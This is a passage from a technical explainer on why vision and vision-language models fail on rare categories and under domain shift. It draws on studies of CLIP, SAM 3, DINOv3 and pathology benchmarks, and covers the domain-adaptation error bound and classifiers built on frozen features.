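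A gain of 20 points, from 30% to 50%, takes a hundredfold increase in images, or 10 points for each tenfold increase. Doubling the number of images adds only about 3 points, because log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. Doubling takes 100 more images for a category that has 100, which may be feasible, but 100,000 more for a category that has 100,000.

The line has to flatten before it reaches 100%, and the formula doesn't apply to a category with no images because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Udandarao and colleagues also averaged the accuracy of concepts with similar counts before drawing the line, so it is a much better guide to the average accuracy of categories of a given rarity than to the accuracy of any single category.

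### Is rarity really the cause?

To test whether models do well on common concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test images, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million image-text pairs. A model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy on a concept still rose in line with the logarithm of how often that concept appeared in the training data.

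A second control tested whether the result depended on some peculiarity of web images. It used models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. The relation was still log-linear.

These controls make a coincidence unlikely, but neither varies the number of images of one category while keeping everything else the same, which would be the most direct test. Rare categories may also be inherently harder to recognize. A worm snake looks like several other small brown snakes, while few things look like a goldfish. Such differences could explain some of the slope.

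Udandarao and colleagues also built a test dataset, Let It Wag!, from 130,000 web images of the 290 concepts with the lowest counts, including "wormsnake", "tropical kingbird" and "eggnog", and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for the larger models. Among them, accuracy on Let It Wag! rose by about 1.58 points for each extra point on ImageNet.

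Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by counting differently. They asked a language model for synonyms of each class name, searched the captions for all of them, and used a second language model to discard false matches, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They then tested OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on nine datasets. The version trained on the LAION-400M dataset averaged 52.5% accuracy on the rarest fifth of the classes and 65.7% on the rest. CLIP's accuracy on the night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes, was below 10%.

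Switching to another web-trained model is unlikely to help with rare categories. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts in four of the collections were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections were gathered and filtered differently. A category that is rare in one of the four is usually rare in the others.

### Names that seldom appear in captions

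CLIP-type models need the name as well as the picture. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, separated the two by changing only the name. They gave OpenCLIP the same photographs twice, first with scientific names, such as *Lepus timidus*, and then with common ones, such as "mountain hare". They also checked how many of the scientific names appear anywhere in the captions of LAION-400M, the model's training data. These are the results for the larger of their two models:

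| Dataset | Scientific names found in captions | Accuracy with scientific names | Accuracy with common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 190 of 200 | 6.9% | 76.3% |
| Aves (birds) | 173 of 200 | 11.1% | 59.0% |
| iNat (many kinds of organism) | 468 of 810 | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Flowers102 | 98 of 102 | 77.3% | 73.5% |

Both runs used the same model and photographs, so the image vectors were identical. On CUB200, those vectors contained enough information to identify three in four birds, but with scientific names, the text encoder placed the class vectors so badly that the model identified only one in fourteen.

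A model seems to link a name to a category only when the name appears often in the training data, next to the right pictures. This explains the results better than the absence of scientific names from the training data, which is the explanation Parashar and colleagues give. Absence fits the iNat result but not the bird result, since 95% of the CUB200 names appear in the captions. Flower names probably appear often enough, with the right pictures, because gardeners and plant sellers regularly use the Latin ones.

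Common names did not rescue every group. The iNat results for the smaller model show how much the groups differ:

| Group in iNat | Species | Accuracy with scientific names | Accuracy with common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 14 | 20.0% | 61.4% |
| Birds | 59 | 6.1% | 37.6% |
| Fungi | 45 | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| Insects | 264 | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| Plants | 336 | 10.8% | 9.4% |

For mammals and birds, much of the problem was the choice of name. For insects, the model was still wrong nine times out of ten when given common names, so the more likely causes are too few images or differences too fine for the image encoder to detect. Common names may also be rare in captions when few people talk about the species. *Species196* (2023) reports a similar pattern on another set of species, where OpenCLIP did best with common names but was still much less accurate than on other fine-grained datasets.

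The problem affects English names as well as Latin ones. Parashar and colleagues (2024) note that "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine", the name used in ImageNet. When they replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym, average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%. Accuracy rose 8.6 points on flowers but only 1.3 on aircraft. Aircraft model numbers have few synonyms, as do many niche category names such as "dead knot", which is already about as plain as it can be.

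### Finding the object but giving it the wrong name

A detector or segmenter can also miss the object altogether. To find out which error is more common, *PrAda* (Rosi, Cermelli and colleagues, 2026) studied FC-CLIP, a segmenter that first proposes outlines for everything in the image and then labels them. The part that proposes outlines was trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. To label each outline, FC-CLIP compares the outline's features with the text vectors of the class names, as CLIP does for whole images.

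Across 28 datasets, they found that the outlines were mostly good but the labels were often wrong. They then ran the model again with help on the labels and compared the scores. According to the main text, they replaced the predicted classes with the true ones, but according to the supplement, they used only the classes actually present. The second method helps less, because the model may still have to choose between several classes. The outlines stay the same under both methods, so any improvement has to come from the labels.

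The table shows the ordinary mAP for six of the datasets and the approximate gain from the hint. The last column gives the score of PrAda, the paper's method, which leaves FC-CLIP's weights unchanged and learns a visual example vector for each class from five labelled images.

| Dataset | FC-CLIP | Gain from the hint | PrAda, five images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 91.5 | under 10 | 94.0 |
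| Chicken | 76.9 | under 10 | 79.0 |
| Cows | 30.2 | 20–30 | 38.3 |
| Electric shaver | 27.3 | over 40 | 73.1 |
| Watermelon | 16.2 | over 40 | 40.7 |
| Brain tumour | 1.6 | over 40 | 4.6 |

Electric shavers are a clear case of a naming failure. Five pictures raised the score by 46 points, so the frozen features must already have described shavers well, and only the link to the name was missing. Watermelons seem to be another case, though the gain was smaller.

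The brain tumour results are harder to explain. FC-CLIP improved a lot with the hint, which means its outlines were often usable, but five examples hardly helped it decide which outlines were tumours. Its features may not separate tumours from healthy tissue, which would be a coverage problem that a better name would not solve. A model that improves a lot when told the answer therefore may not be able to learn it from a few examples.

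Carion and colleagues' tests of SAM 3 provide similar evidence on multimodal language models, because they scored finding and naming separately. Their main metric, cgF1, multiplies two numbers. The first measures how well the model outlines objects in images that contain the named thing. The second, a correlation between −1 and 1, measures how well it decides whether the named thing is in the image. On wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74.0 for its outlines, not far behind SAM 3's 80.7, but only 0.36 for deciding whether the named species was there, against SAM 3's 0.82. Gemini could outline the animal but often accepted the wrong name for it or rejected the right one.

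Another of their experiments suggests how a model learns to avoid this. For each training image, they added names of absent things that an earlier version of SAM 3 had confused with something in the image. A photograph of a Siamese cat might get "tabby cat", for example. With 30 such names per image, the score for deciding whether the object was present rose from 0.44 to 0.68, while the score for outlines stayed at about 62. Ordinary captions rarely include such names, since people describe what a picture shows and not what it could be mistaken for.

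The failure may also occur in the language model, after the image encoder has processed the image. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows a street scene in which LLaVA, an open multimodal model, calls a clearly visible bollard a traffic light. LLaVA's attention weights, which control how much each part of the image contributes to the next word, were low for the bollard. This is one example from an older model, and the low attention could just as easily be a symptom of the error as its cause. But the example fits the finding on crops that linear probes can separate classes the same models fail to name.

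### Will larger training sets solve the problem?

More training data helps rare categories. In 2024 tests by Parashar and colleagues, OpenCLIP's accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes rose from 52.5% with LAION-400M to 58.4% with LAION-2B, a training set about five times as large. Accuracy on the other classes rose by 2.9 points, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 13.2 points to 10.2.

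The log-linear formula can be used to estimate how much data further gains would take. On a log scale, a fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold one, so a gain of 5.9 points implies a slope of about 8 points per tenfold increase. Raising the score on rare classes by another 10 points would then take about 16 times as much data, or more than 30 billion pairs. This is a crude estimate from two models, and it assumes that every class grows at the same rate as the whole collection. Still, the largest image-text training sets are already bigger than that, so the amount of data needed doesn't by itself rule out such a gain.

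SAM 3 is the best argument for optimism. On iNaturalist and on FathomNet, a collection of underwater images, Carion and colleagues report these cgF1 scores, with a maximum of 100:

| Model | iNaturalist | FathomNet |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 65.8 | 51.5 |
| LLMDet | 32.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6 | 2.1 |
| OWLv2 (best version) | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On FathomNet, the other models found almost nothing, while SAM 3 did about as well as it did on more ordinary images. But SAM 3 had trained on images from both wildlife collections, which belong to a part of the benchmark with ten image sources. Only 8% of the phrases across those ten sources were new to it, and the true share may be even lower because that figure ignores a synthetic training set with another 38 million phrases. The wildlife scores are good evidence that a general model can learn specialist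 categories when its developers include them in training, but weak evidence that it can recognise categories that were left out.

Another part of the benchmark, which covers driving, gardens, clothing, drone footage and camera traps, is a better test of new phrases because 57% of its phrases were new. SAM 3 scored 42.6 there, compared with 49.6 on the part where 8% were new. The drop is modest, though the images also differ between the two parts, and a new phrase is not always a new category. For example, a model that has learned "striped shirt" and "red cat" may have little trouble with "striped cat".

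The advantage disappears on very unusual categories. SAM 3 scored 15.2 mAP on Roboflow100-VL without adaptation, slightly below Grounding DINO's 15.7. It scored 9.0 on the industrial datasets and 2.6 on the medical ones, although its training data included several medical and microscopy collections. It is also built on Meta's Perception Encoder, which had one of the largest image-text training sets. Carion and colleagues attribute the low score to dataset-specific prompts, and some class names are opaque. But opaque names don't seem to be the whole explanation, because SAM 3 also scored poorly on the many datasets with ordinary names.

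The content of the training set seems to matter more than its size. In shorter training runs, Carion and colleagues started with existing public datasets, and the model scored 23.7 on the main part of their benchmark. Adding 1.7 billion automatically labelled image-phrase pairs raised the score to 32.8. Adding 146 million carefully checked pairs instead, less than a tenth as many, raised it to 45.5. To build the checked set, they searched a catalogue of 22.4 million entries based on Wikidata for concepts on which earlier versions of SAM 3 failed. When the model couldn't find something by its exact name, such as *Zanclus cornutus*, a reef fish, they prompted it with a broader name to get the outline, then had people and other models check the result.

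This approach needs images to start with. Parashar and colleagues looked at the collection behind MetaCLIP, Meta's reconstruction of CLIP's training data, which also capped each search query at 20,000 images. The average query matched about 1,200, and more than half matched fewer than 50. These included "tailed frog", "gyromitra" (a fungus) and "poke bonnet" (an old-fashioned hat). Raising the cap would add no images for these queries, because the collection already included every match.

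People do at least photograph frogs and hats and post the pictures. Factories have little reason to publish pictures of their faulty welds, and hospitals can't freely share scans, so such categories are probably even scarcer on the web, although unpublished images are hard to count. Researchers sometimes release these images in a dataset, as happened with the sawmill, but the dataset only helps with the defects it contains, as photographed in that mill. Some defects, such as the mill's "overgrown" type, are rare even at the source.

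## How does a change in the images lower accuracy on categories the model knows?

A model can learn a category from thousands of images and still miss it in pictures taken with a different camera, from a different angle or in a different place. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a network to recognise tumour tissue in microscope slides of lymph nodes from three hospitals. It classified 93.2% of other image patches from those hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital it had never seen, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The task was the same, but the hospitals differed in staining, scanners and patients. Such a difference between the training data and the target domain is called a domain shift.

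### Three kinds of domain shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. A shift can change p(x), the mix of images the model receives; p(y), the proportion of each class; or p(y|x), the correct label for a given image.

A sawmill could meet all three changes. If it installs a new camera, every board looks slightly different, which changes p(x). If it starts buying timber from another forest, dead knots may become much more common, which changes p(y), although each dead knot looks the same as before. And if a customer counts partly joined knots as dead when the old rules counted them as live, p(y|x) changes because the same photograph now has a different correct label. A model that reproduces the old labels perfectly will misclassify those knots.

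Real shifts usually mix these kinds. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), a test of eight models on pathology images, separates them as far as public data allow. One part of the test uses five hospitals that share one definition of a tumour, so only the scanner, the staining and the patients change. Koyun also took equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital. Splitting the data by whole slides would have left some portions with 0.1% tumour patches and others with 83%.

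Koyun also tested classifiers on a dataset whose labels meant something different from the labels used in training. The classifiers were trained to separate two kinds of bowel polyp, then tested on separating tumour from normal tissue in lymph nodes. Koyun compared the predicted probability of a tumour with how often there was one. For four large pathology models, the average gap grew from about 0.23 with few polyp labels to between 0.44 and 0.49 with all of them. More training data made the probabilities worse because the classifiers became more confident in a distinction that didn't match the tumour labels. The other three dataset pairs showed this weakly or not at all, and the tissue changed along with the labels, so the labels may not be the only cause. Between the five hospitals, where the label definition stayed the same, more labels generally improved the probabilities. Before collecting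 more labels, it is therefore worth checking that the existing ones mean what the new users need.

### Why rare defects produce so many false alarms

A change in class proportions can ruin a detector's results without making it any worse at its job. Suppose a detector catches 90% of defective items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. These are its results on 10,000 items:

| Share of items that are defective | Defects caught | False alarms | Precision |
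|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

If r is the share of defects caught, f the share of sound items flagged, and π the share of items that are defective, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a detector catches 90% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. If half the items are defective, about 5% of its alarms are false, but if only 1% are defective, about 85% are false. Accuracy still rises from 92.5% to 95%, so it doesn't reveal the problem. To regain 95% precision at the 1% defect rate while still catching 90% of defects, the detector could flag only about one sound item in 2,100, roughly a hundredth of its current false alarm rate.

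Positive cases are often far more common in test sets than in ordinary use. The WILDS tumour dataset is split evenly between patches with and without tumour, so an accuracy of 70.3%, or even 93.2%, is a poor guide to what share of the patches a model flags would contain tumour in a laboratory where most tissue is healthy.

This kind of shift is the easiest to correct, provided that the model's probabilities were sound before the shift and each class still looks the same. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of good and defective items gives an item a 90% chance of being defective, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of items in the factory are defective, the odds before looking at any image are 1 to 99, rather than the 1 to 1 of the training set. Multiplying 9 by 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. The correction needs a decent estimate of how common defects are,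 but no new training.

A classifier that isn't adjusted for new class proportions still favours the categories that were common in its training data. In the sawmill data described earlier, live knots outnumber blue stains by 221 to 1, and training tends to build such ratios into the constants bₖ of the final layer. At a mill with a lot of blue stain, the classifier would choose "live knot" too often in doubtful cases.

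### How a different image changes the features

A classifier on top of a general model receives only the image's features, so a new camera affects its answers only by changing those features. Suppose a linear classifier scores a knot 0.4 higher for "dead knot" than for "live knot". The mill then changes its lamps, which adds roughly the same vector δ to the features of every image. The gap changes by (w_dead − w_live)·δ, where w_dead and w_live are the classifier's weight vectors for the two categories. If that product is −0.6, the gap becomes −0.2 and the answer changes to "live knot". If δ is at right angles to the difference between the weight vectors, the product is zero and the answer stays the same, however different the images look to a person. Real changes affect each image differently, but this is why some obvious changes do no harm while some subtle ones do a lot.

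**Sensor.** Different cameras and scanners produce images that differ in colour, noise and sharpness, and in pathology, differences in staining also change the image. *WILDS* cites earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in data like its own. *HERO* (2026) warns that if a pathology model's features record the hospital, scanner or stain, every classifier built on them inherits that information.

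Researchers measure this with a robustness index, introduced in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). The index is based on whether a tumour patch's neighbours in a model's feature space are mostly other tumours or mostly patches from the same hospital, which shows whether biology or the hospital dominates the features. The ten pathology models in that study varied widely in robustness. The benchmark used in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) extends the test to 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Pre-training on millions of pathology images evidently doesn't remove the problem by itself.

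**Resolution and object size.** A vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches. An object that fills one patch makes up about 0.5% of the image, so the background can easily dominate a feature vector that summarises the whole image. Objects in satellite images may be even smaller. DIOR, the remote-sensing dataset on which SAM 3 did poorly, includes images with resolutions from 0.5 to 30 metres per pixel. A car four metres long is eight pixels long at 0.5 metres per pixel and too small to see at 30. Enlarging the image gives the object more patches but can't restore detail that the sensor didn't record.

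**Viewpoint.** Most photographs on the web are taken from near the ground, so a model may link the word "church" to parts such as a steeple and a door. An image taken from directly above doesn't show those parts, and the church's roof looks much like other roofs.

A transformer mixes information between patches, so an object's background also affects its features. This often helps, since a dark blob on water is more likely to be a boat than a car, but it can lower accuracy when the background changes.

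### SAM 3 on aerial images

The 2026 tests of SAM 3 in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* show how viewpoint and size affect accuracy on objects with mostly familiar names. Given only class names, SAM 3 averaged 16.8 mAP@50 on DIOR, but its scores varied widely between classes. It scored 91.4 on aeroplanes and 55.7 on stadiums, but only 1.0 on windmills, 0.01 on baseball fields and 0 on airports. The high scores show that the view from above is not an obstacle in itself. An aeroplane has a distinctive outline from that angle, whereas an airport is a large, varied area with no single outline.

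To find out what kind of error caused the low average, Dabaja and Celik added an oracle condition to their tests, meaning one that uses information a real user would not have. They used the true labels to set SAM 3's score to zero for every class absent from the image, which removed all false alarms about absent classes. The average rose only from 16.8 to 19.2, so most of the loss came from objects in the image that SAM 3 failed to find or box properly.

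They then gave SAM 3 a box around one real example in the same image, without any class name, and the score rose to 80.9. That rise overstates the improvement, because the example itself counts as a correct detection and SAM 3 searched only for classes that were present. Airports went from 0 to 98.9, but most of their images probably contain little to find besides the example. Classes that usually appear in groups are better evidence. Storage tanks rose from 38.2 to 73.5 and tennis courts from 45.5 to 89.9. This suggests that SAM 3 can recognise many aerial objects when given an overhead example, and that its difficulty with them is in connecting the name to the overhead view.

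A better description helps less when an object covers only a few pixels. With names alone, SAM 3 scored an ordinary mAP of 5.1 on small objects (those with an area below 32 × 32 pixels), 13.7 on medium ones and 18.8 on large ones. With a name, an example box and the oracle together, the scores rose to 40.3, 64.4 and 80.9, so small objects still lagged far behind. On iSAID, a second aerial dataset, the same help raised the score for small vehicles only from 6.8 to 9.0, while the score for roundabouts rose from 8.1 to 64.4.

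Dabaja and Celik suggest that ground-level training images explain the failures with names, and that lost resolution explains the failures with small objects. They present both as hypotheses because they didn't examine the model's features or repeat the tests at other resolutions. There is also evidence that viewpoint doesn't explain every failure. On AID, a set of aerial scenes in 30 categories, the largest CLIP model in their comparison classified 69.3% correctly without adaptation, while SAM 3 classified 38.7% correctly. SAM 3 was not designed to classify whole scenes, but CLIP's result shows that a model can learn a good deal about how scenes look from above through general web training.

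### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the object. If a wildlife camera is fixed beside a waterhole where 95% of the animals are zebras, a network could label every image of the waterhole "zebra" and be right 95% of the time without using any pixel of the animal. Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the loss, and a fixed background is easier to learn than a striped animal half hidden in grass. If the camera is moved to a forest, this rule no longer works, and the network may label a passing zebra as whichever animal was common in front of similar trees in the training data.

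Ordinary testing doesn't catch the shortcut when the test photographs come from the same camera, because the shortcut works on them too. Some researchers therefore alter the background. Waterbirds, a dataset mentioned in *WILDS*, contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, so a seabird may appear in front of a forest. A large drop in accuracy on such images is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the bird is unchanged.

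Factory and hospital images can contain many shortcuts. If a manufacturer photographed all its bad welds during one night shift, a network could learn to identify them by the lighting rather than by their defects. A more reliable test set includes good and bad welds from both day and night shifts, ideally from a production line absent from the training data.

### Camera traps and hospitals

The camera-trap part of *WILDS* applies this kind of test to 203,029 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 cameras. The training photographs come from more than 200 of the cameras, and the test photographs come from others. A standard network had a macro F1 score, which gives rare and common species equal weight, of 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. Shortcuts may cause some of the drop, but lighting, camera angle, vegetation and the mix of animals also change, so the scores don't isolate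 their effect.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports later results for a mid-sized CLIP model on the same task. Its method, SAE-FT, discourages fine-tuning from adding internal features that the original model didn't use for an image.

| Model | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, 2020 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
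| CLIP, zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | −2.3 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 |
| CLIP, SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 |

Zero-shot CLIP scores poorly on both familiar and new cameras, and no worse on the new ones, because all the cameras are equally new to it. Training on the familiar cameras raises both scores but raises the familiar one more, which creates the gap. Training is still worthwhile, because it raises the score on new cameras from 11.0 to 38.1. Larger models do better still. By 2023, a combination of large fine-tuned CLIP models had reached 46.0 on new cameras and 59.9 on familiar ones, a gap of about 14 points.

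For tumour slides, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the *WILDS* baseline with the same older type of network, DenseNet-121. The network was 96.6% accurate at the training hospitals, 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at another. Accuracy at one new hospital is evidently a poor guide to accuracy at the next. In the original experiment, accuracy at the new hospital also varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs that differed only in their random choices.

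Accuracy can also drop because the new images are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded ears are difficult to tell apart even for a detector trained there. To account for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second detector on a mixture of old and new regions and tested it and the original on the same new images. The second detector scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, so about 14 points were due to the shift. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for every dataset. The tumour and camera-trap gaps are between accuracies on different images, although cameras assigned to training and testing at random should be about equally difficult on average.

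*WILDS* also makes harmful shifts look more common than they are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large drops in accuracy. They left out others where accuracy held up, including one on recognising objects in images taken from cars in different locations. A change of location is a reason to retest a model, but its accuracy may not drop.

### A mathematical limit on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do in a new domain. For a task with two classes, and leaving out a term for the limited number of images, it is:

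εT(h) ≤ εS(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the classifier, εS(h) is its error rate in the source domain, where it was trained, and εT(h) is its error rate in the target domain.

The divergence d measures how differently classifiers can behave in the two domains. Any two classifiers of the same family, such as two linear ones, disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all such pairs.

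The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in the family achieves. A small λ means a single classifier could do well in both domains. A change in the meaning of labels makes λ large. For example, if two mills photograph identical boards but label 10% of them differently, every classifier must be wrong on those boards at one mill or the other, so λ is at least 10%.

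The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best joint classifier.

1. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on target images at most ½d more often than on source images.
3. On source images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

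Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

One can estimate how far apart the domains are from unlabelled images, by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If the best such classifier has error rate e on equal numbers of each, half of a simpler version of the divergence equals 1 − 2e. This is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it makes no mistakes. For linear classifiers, the ½d in the bound is at least this large.

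When domains are easy to tell apart, as they often are, the bound is correct but too loose to help predict the error. Suppose a classifier can identify whether a tissue patch comes from the old hospitals or the new one 95% of the time. Then e is 0.05 and ½d is at least 0.90. Adding the source error of 6.8% from *WILDS* gives an upper limit of about 97%, before adding λ. The actual error at the new hospital was 29.7%, and random guessing would give 50%.

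The bound is so loose because d depends on the worst pair of classifiers in the family, not on the classifier in use. A colour cast that makes images from two hospitals easy to tell apart raises d even if the tumour classifier ignores colour. The term for limited data is worse: for a linear classifier on 1,024 features, with 10,000 unlabelled images from each domain and 95% confidence, it is about 5.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 61 million images from each domain.

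The bound is more useful for showing which problems need labels. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related version with separate terms for a change in the images and a change in the correct labels. Methods that reduce the divergence, usually by making features from the two domains similar, address only the first. In the version by Ben-David and colleagues, nobody can estimate λ from unlabelled target images, because it depends on the correct labels. A mill with a new camera can therefore compare its old and new pictures without labelling any, but someone who knows the new rules has to label some boards to find out whether "dead knot" still means the same thing.

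## When is a small classifier on frozen features enough?

A small classifier on frozen features is often enough when the features already separate the categories and the model lacks only usable names for them. The classifier needs some labelled images of each category and can run on a laptop. In the best cases, it matches a network trained in full on the same labels. It fails when the features lack the details that distinguish the categories, as general models' features often do on tumour slides.

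### Three ways to classify with frozen features

In all three methods, the frozen model turns each labelled image into a vector z of D numbers, usually scaled to length 1. It does the same for each new image, and the classifier compares the new vector with what it has stored or learned from the labelled images.

The nearest-neighbour method finds the k labelled vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the new image's vector and picks the most common label among them. With k = 1, it copies the label of the most similar image. The method works well for a category with several distinct appearances, such as cracks that run along the grain or across it. But with k = 5, a category with only two labelled images is usually outvoted, because it can supply at most two of the five labels.

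A prototype is the average vector of a class's labelled images:

μₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ zᵢ, summed over the nₖ images with label k

A prototype classifier averages the features of each class's labeled images and gives a new image the label of the closest average. Averaging reduces the effect of unusual images, which helps when there are few labels, but if a class includes two kinds of crack, their average may resemble neither.

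A linear probe gives each class a score wₖ·z + bₖ and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, like the final layer of a supervised classifier. Training chooses the weights that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | zᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct labels yᵢ high probabilities. The second keeps the weights small, which matters most when there are more features than images. The loss has only one minimum, so the result doesn't depend on the random starting point.

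A prototype classifier is a special case of a linear classifier. The negative squared distance from a feature vector z to a prototype μₖ expands to 2μₖ·z − ‖μₖ‖² − ‖z‖². The last term is the same for every class, which leaves weights wₖ = 2μₖ and bias bₖ = −‖μₖ‖². A linear probe can learn these values, but it can also learn to ignore features that don't help.

Suppose each knot has only two features, one for brightness and one for a dark ring, and only the ring distinguishes dead knots from live ones. Two labelled dead knots have the values (10, 1) and (2, 1), and two live ones have (1, 0) and (5, 0). A new dead knot in dim light has (0, 1). Its nearest neighbour is the live knot at (1, 0), and the live prototype at (3, 0) is also closer than the dead one at (6, 1), so nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers both label it live. A linear probe can classify it correctly by splitting the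 knots at a ring value of 0.5.

The table counts the numbers each method needs for 20 classes and 1,024 features, with ten labelled images per class.

| Method | Numbers stored | Learned by training |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 200 × 1,024 = 204,800 | 0 |
| Prototypes | 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 | 0 |
| Linear probe | 20 × 1,024 + 20 = 20,500 | 20,500 |

A vision transformer that outputs 1,024 features typically has about 300 million weights, so the probe adds less than 0.01% to it.

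*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares nearest neighbours with a linear probe on CT scans labelled for 18 abnormalities. The main score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random scan with an abnormality scores higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.798 and nearest neighbours 0.737 on features from a mid-sized DINOv3 model.

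With the largest model tested, the probe found 73% of the abnormalities and nearest neighbours found only 25%, yet nearest neighbours had the higher accuracy, at 79.7% compared with 72.2%. Accuracy can mislead when most scans lack a given abnormality.

### Separating classes without naming them

Zero-shot CLIP computes its class weights from class names, whereas a probe learns them from labeled images, with each label represented only as a number. A probe on OpenCLIP's image vectors would therefore have been equally accurate with common and scientific bird names, although OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed between them.

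Features can group images by species even without labels. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) clustered images by their features and compared the clusters with the true species using the V-measure, which is 1 when each cluster contains a single species and each species stays in a single cluster. In one of its set-ups, DINOv3 scored 0.96 on birds and 0.95 on mammals, while SigLIP, which was trained with text, scored 0.68 and 0.64. A biologist could name each DINOv3 cluster by looking at a few of its images.

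With enough labels, a linear probe can distinguish thousands of species. Siméoni and colleagues report 89.8% accuracy for the largest DINOv3 model on iNaturalist 2021, which has 10,000 species. At 4,096 features per image, that probe has about 41 million weights, so it is not small in absolute terms. On the 200 bird species of CUB200, DINOv3 reached 92.4% and a large SigLIP model 90.3%. SigLIP averaged slightly higher across twelve smaller datasets, at 93.7% against 93.0%, but most of these cover familiar subjects such as food, cars and pets.

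### When the detail is missing from the features

If a model gives a sound weld and a cracked one the same vector, every classifier on those features must assign them the same label. More often the vectors differ slightly, but by much less than they vary for other reasons. Suppose that, along the direction that best separates two equally common classes, each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible threshold is right about 98% of the time if the class averages are 4 apart, 84% if they are 2 apart, and only 52% if they are 0.1 apart. More labels help the classifier find that threshold, but they can't move the averages further apart.

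Pre-training can push such averages together. If one crop of a board contains a hairline crack and another doesn't, DINO's loss still favours similar outputs for both. This may make the network less sensitive to the crack, at least in the vector that summarises the whole image.

An earlier layer sometimes provides better features than the final one. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a system for operating an electron microscope, uses DINOv3 to compare small areas of an image. It takes features from layer 5, an early layer, because later layers carry proportionally more information about position in the image and less about the shape and texture of the material. Trying several layers does not require training the model.

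Shrinking an image can destroy detail before the model receives it. If a whole sawmill image is shrunk from 2,800 pixels wide to 224, a common input size, a vertical crack five pixels wide becomes 0.4 pixels wide. Cutting the image into 65 tiles keeps the crack at its original size, but the model must then run 65 times per image.

Higher image resolution can help a small classifier on frozen features, but the gain varies between datasets. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, trained such a classifier on features from the largest DINOv3 model. Moving from 224 × 224 to 512 × 512 pixels raised the AUC from 82.8 to 86.8, on a scale of 0 to 100, on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of mostly adult X-rays. On children's X-rays, it rose only from 68.8 to 69.4. When they trained all the weights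 of smaller models, the extra pixels improved results most for small lesions and made little difference for large findings such as an enlarged heart.

Higher resolution doesn't always help, however. When Liu and colleagues ran tests on another set of chest X-rays, all the DINOv3 models scored highest at 512 × 512 pixels and worse at higher resolutions.

### Frozen features against example images in a prompt

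A project with a few labelled images could also put them in a multimodal language model's prompt. *Mind the Gap* (Stevens, Rayeed and Kline, 2025) compared this with training a classifier on a vision model's frozen features. The comparison used NeWT, a set of 164 yes-or-no tasks on wildlife photographs. Each task has equal numbers of both answers, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary, straight or curved, with the widest margin between two groups.

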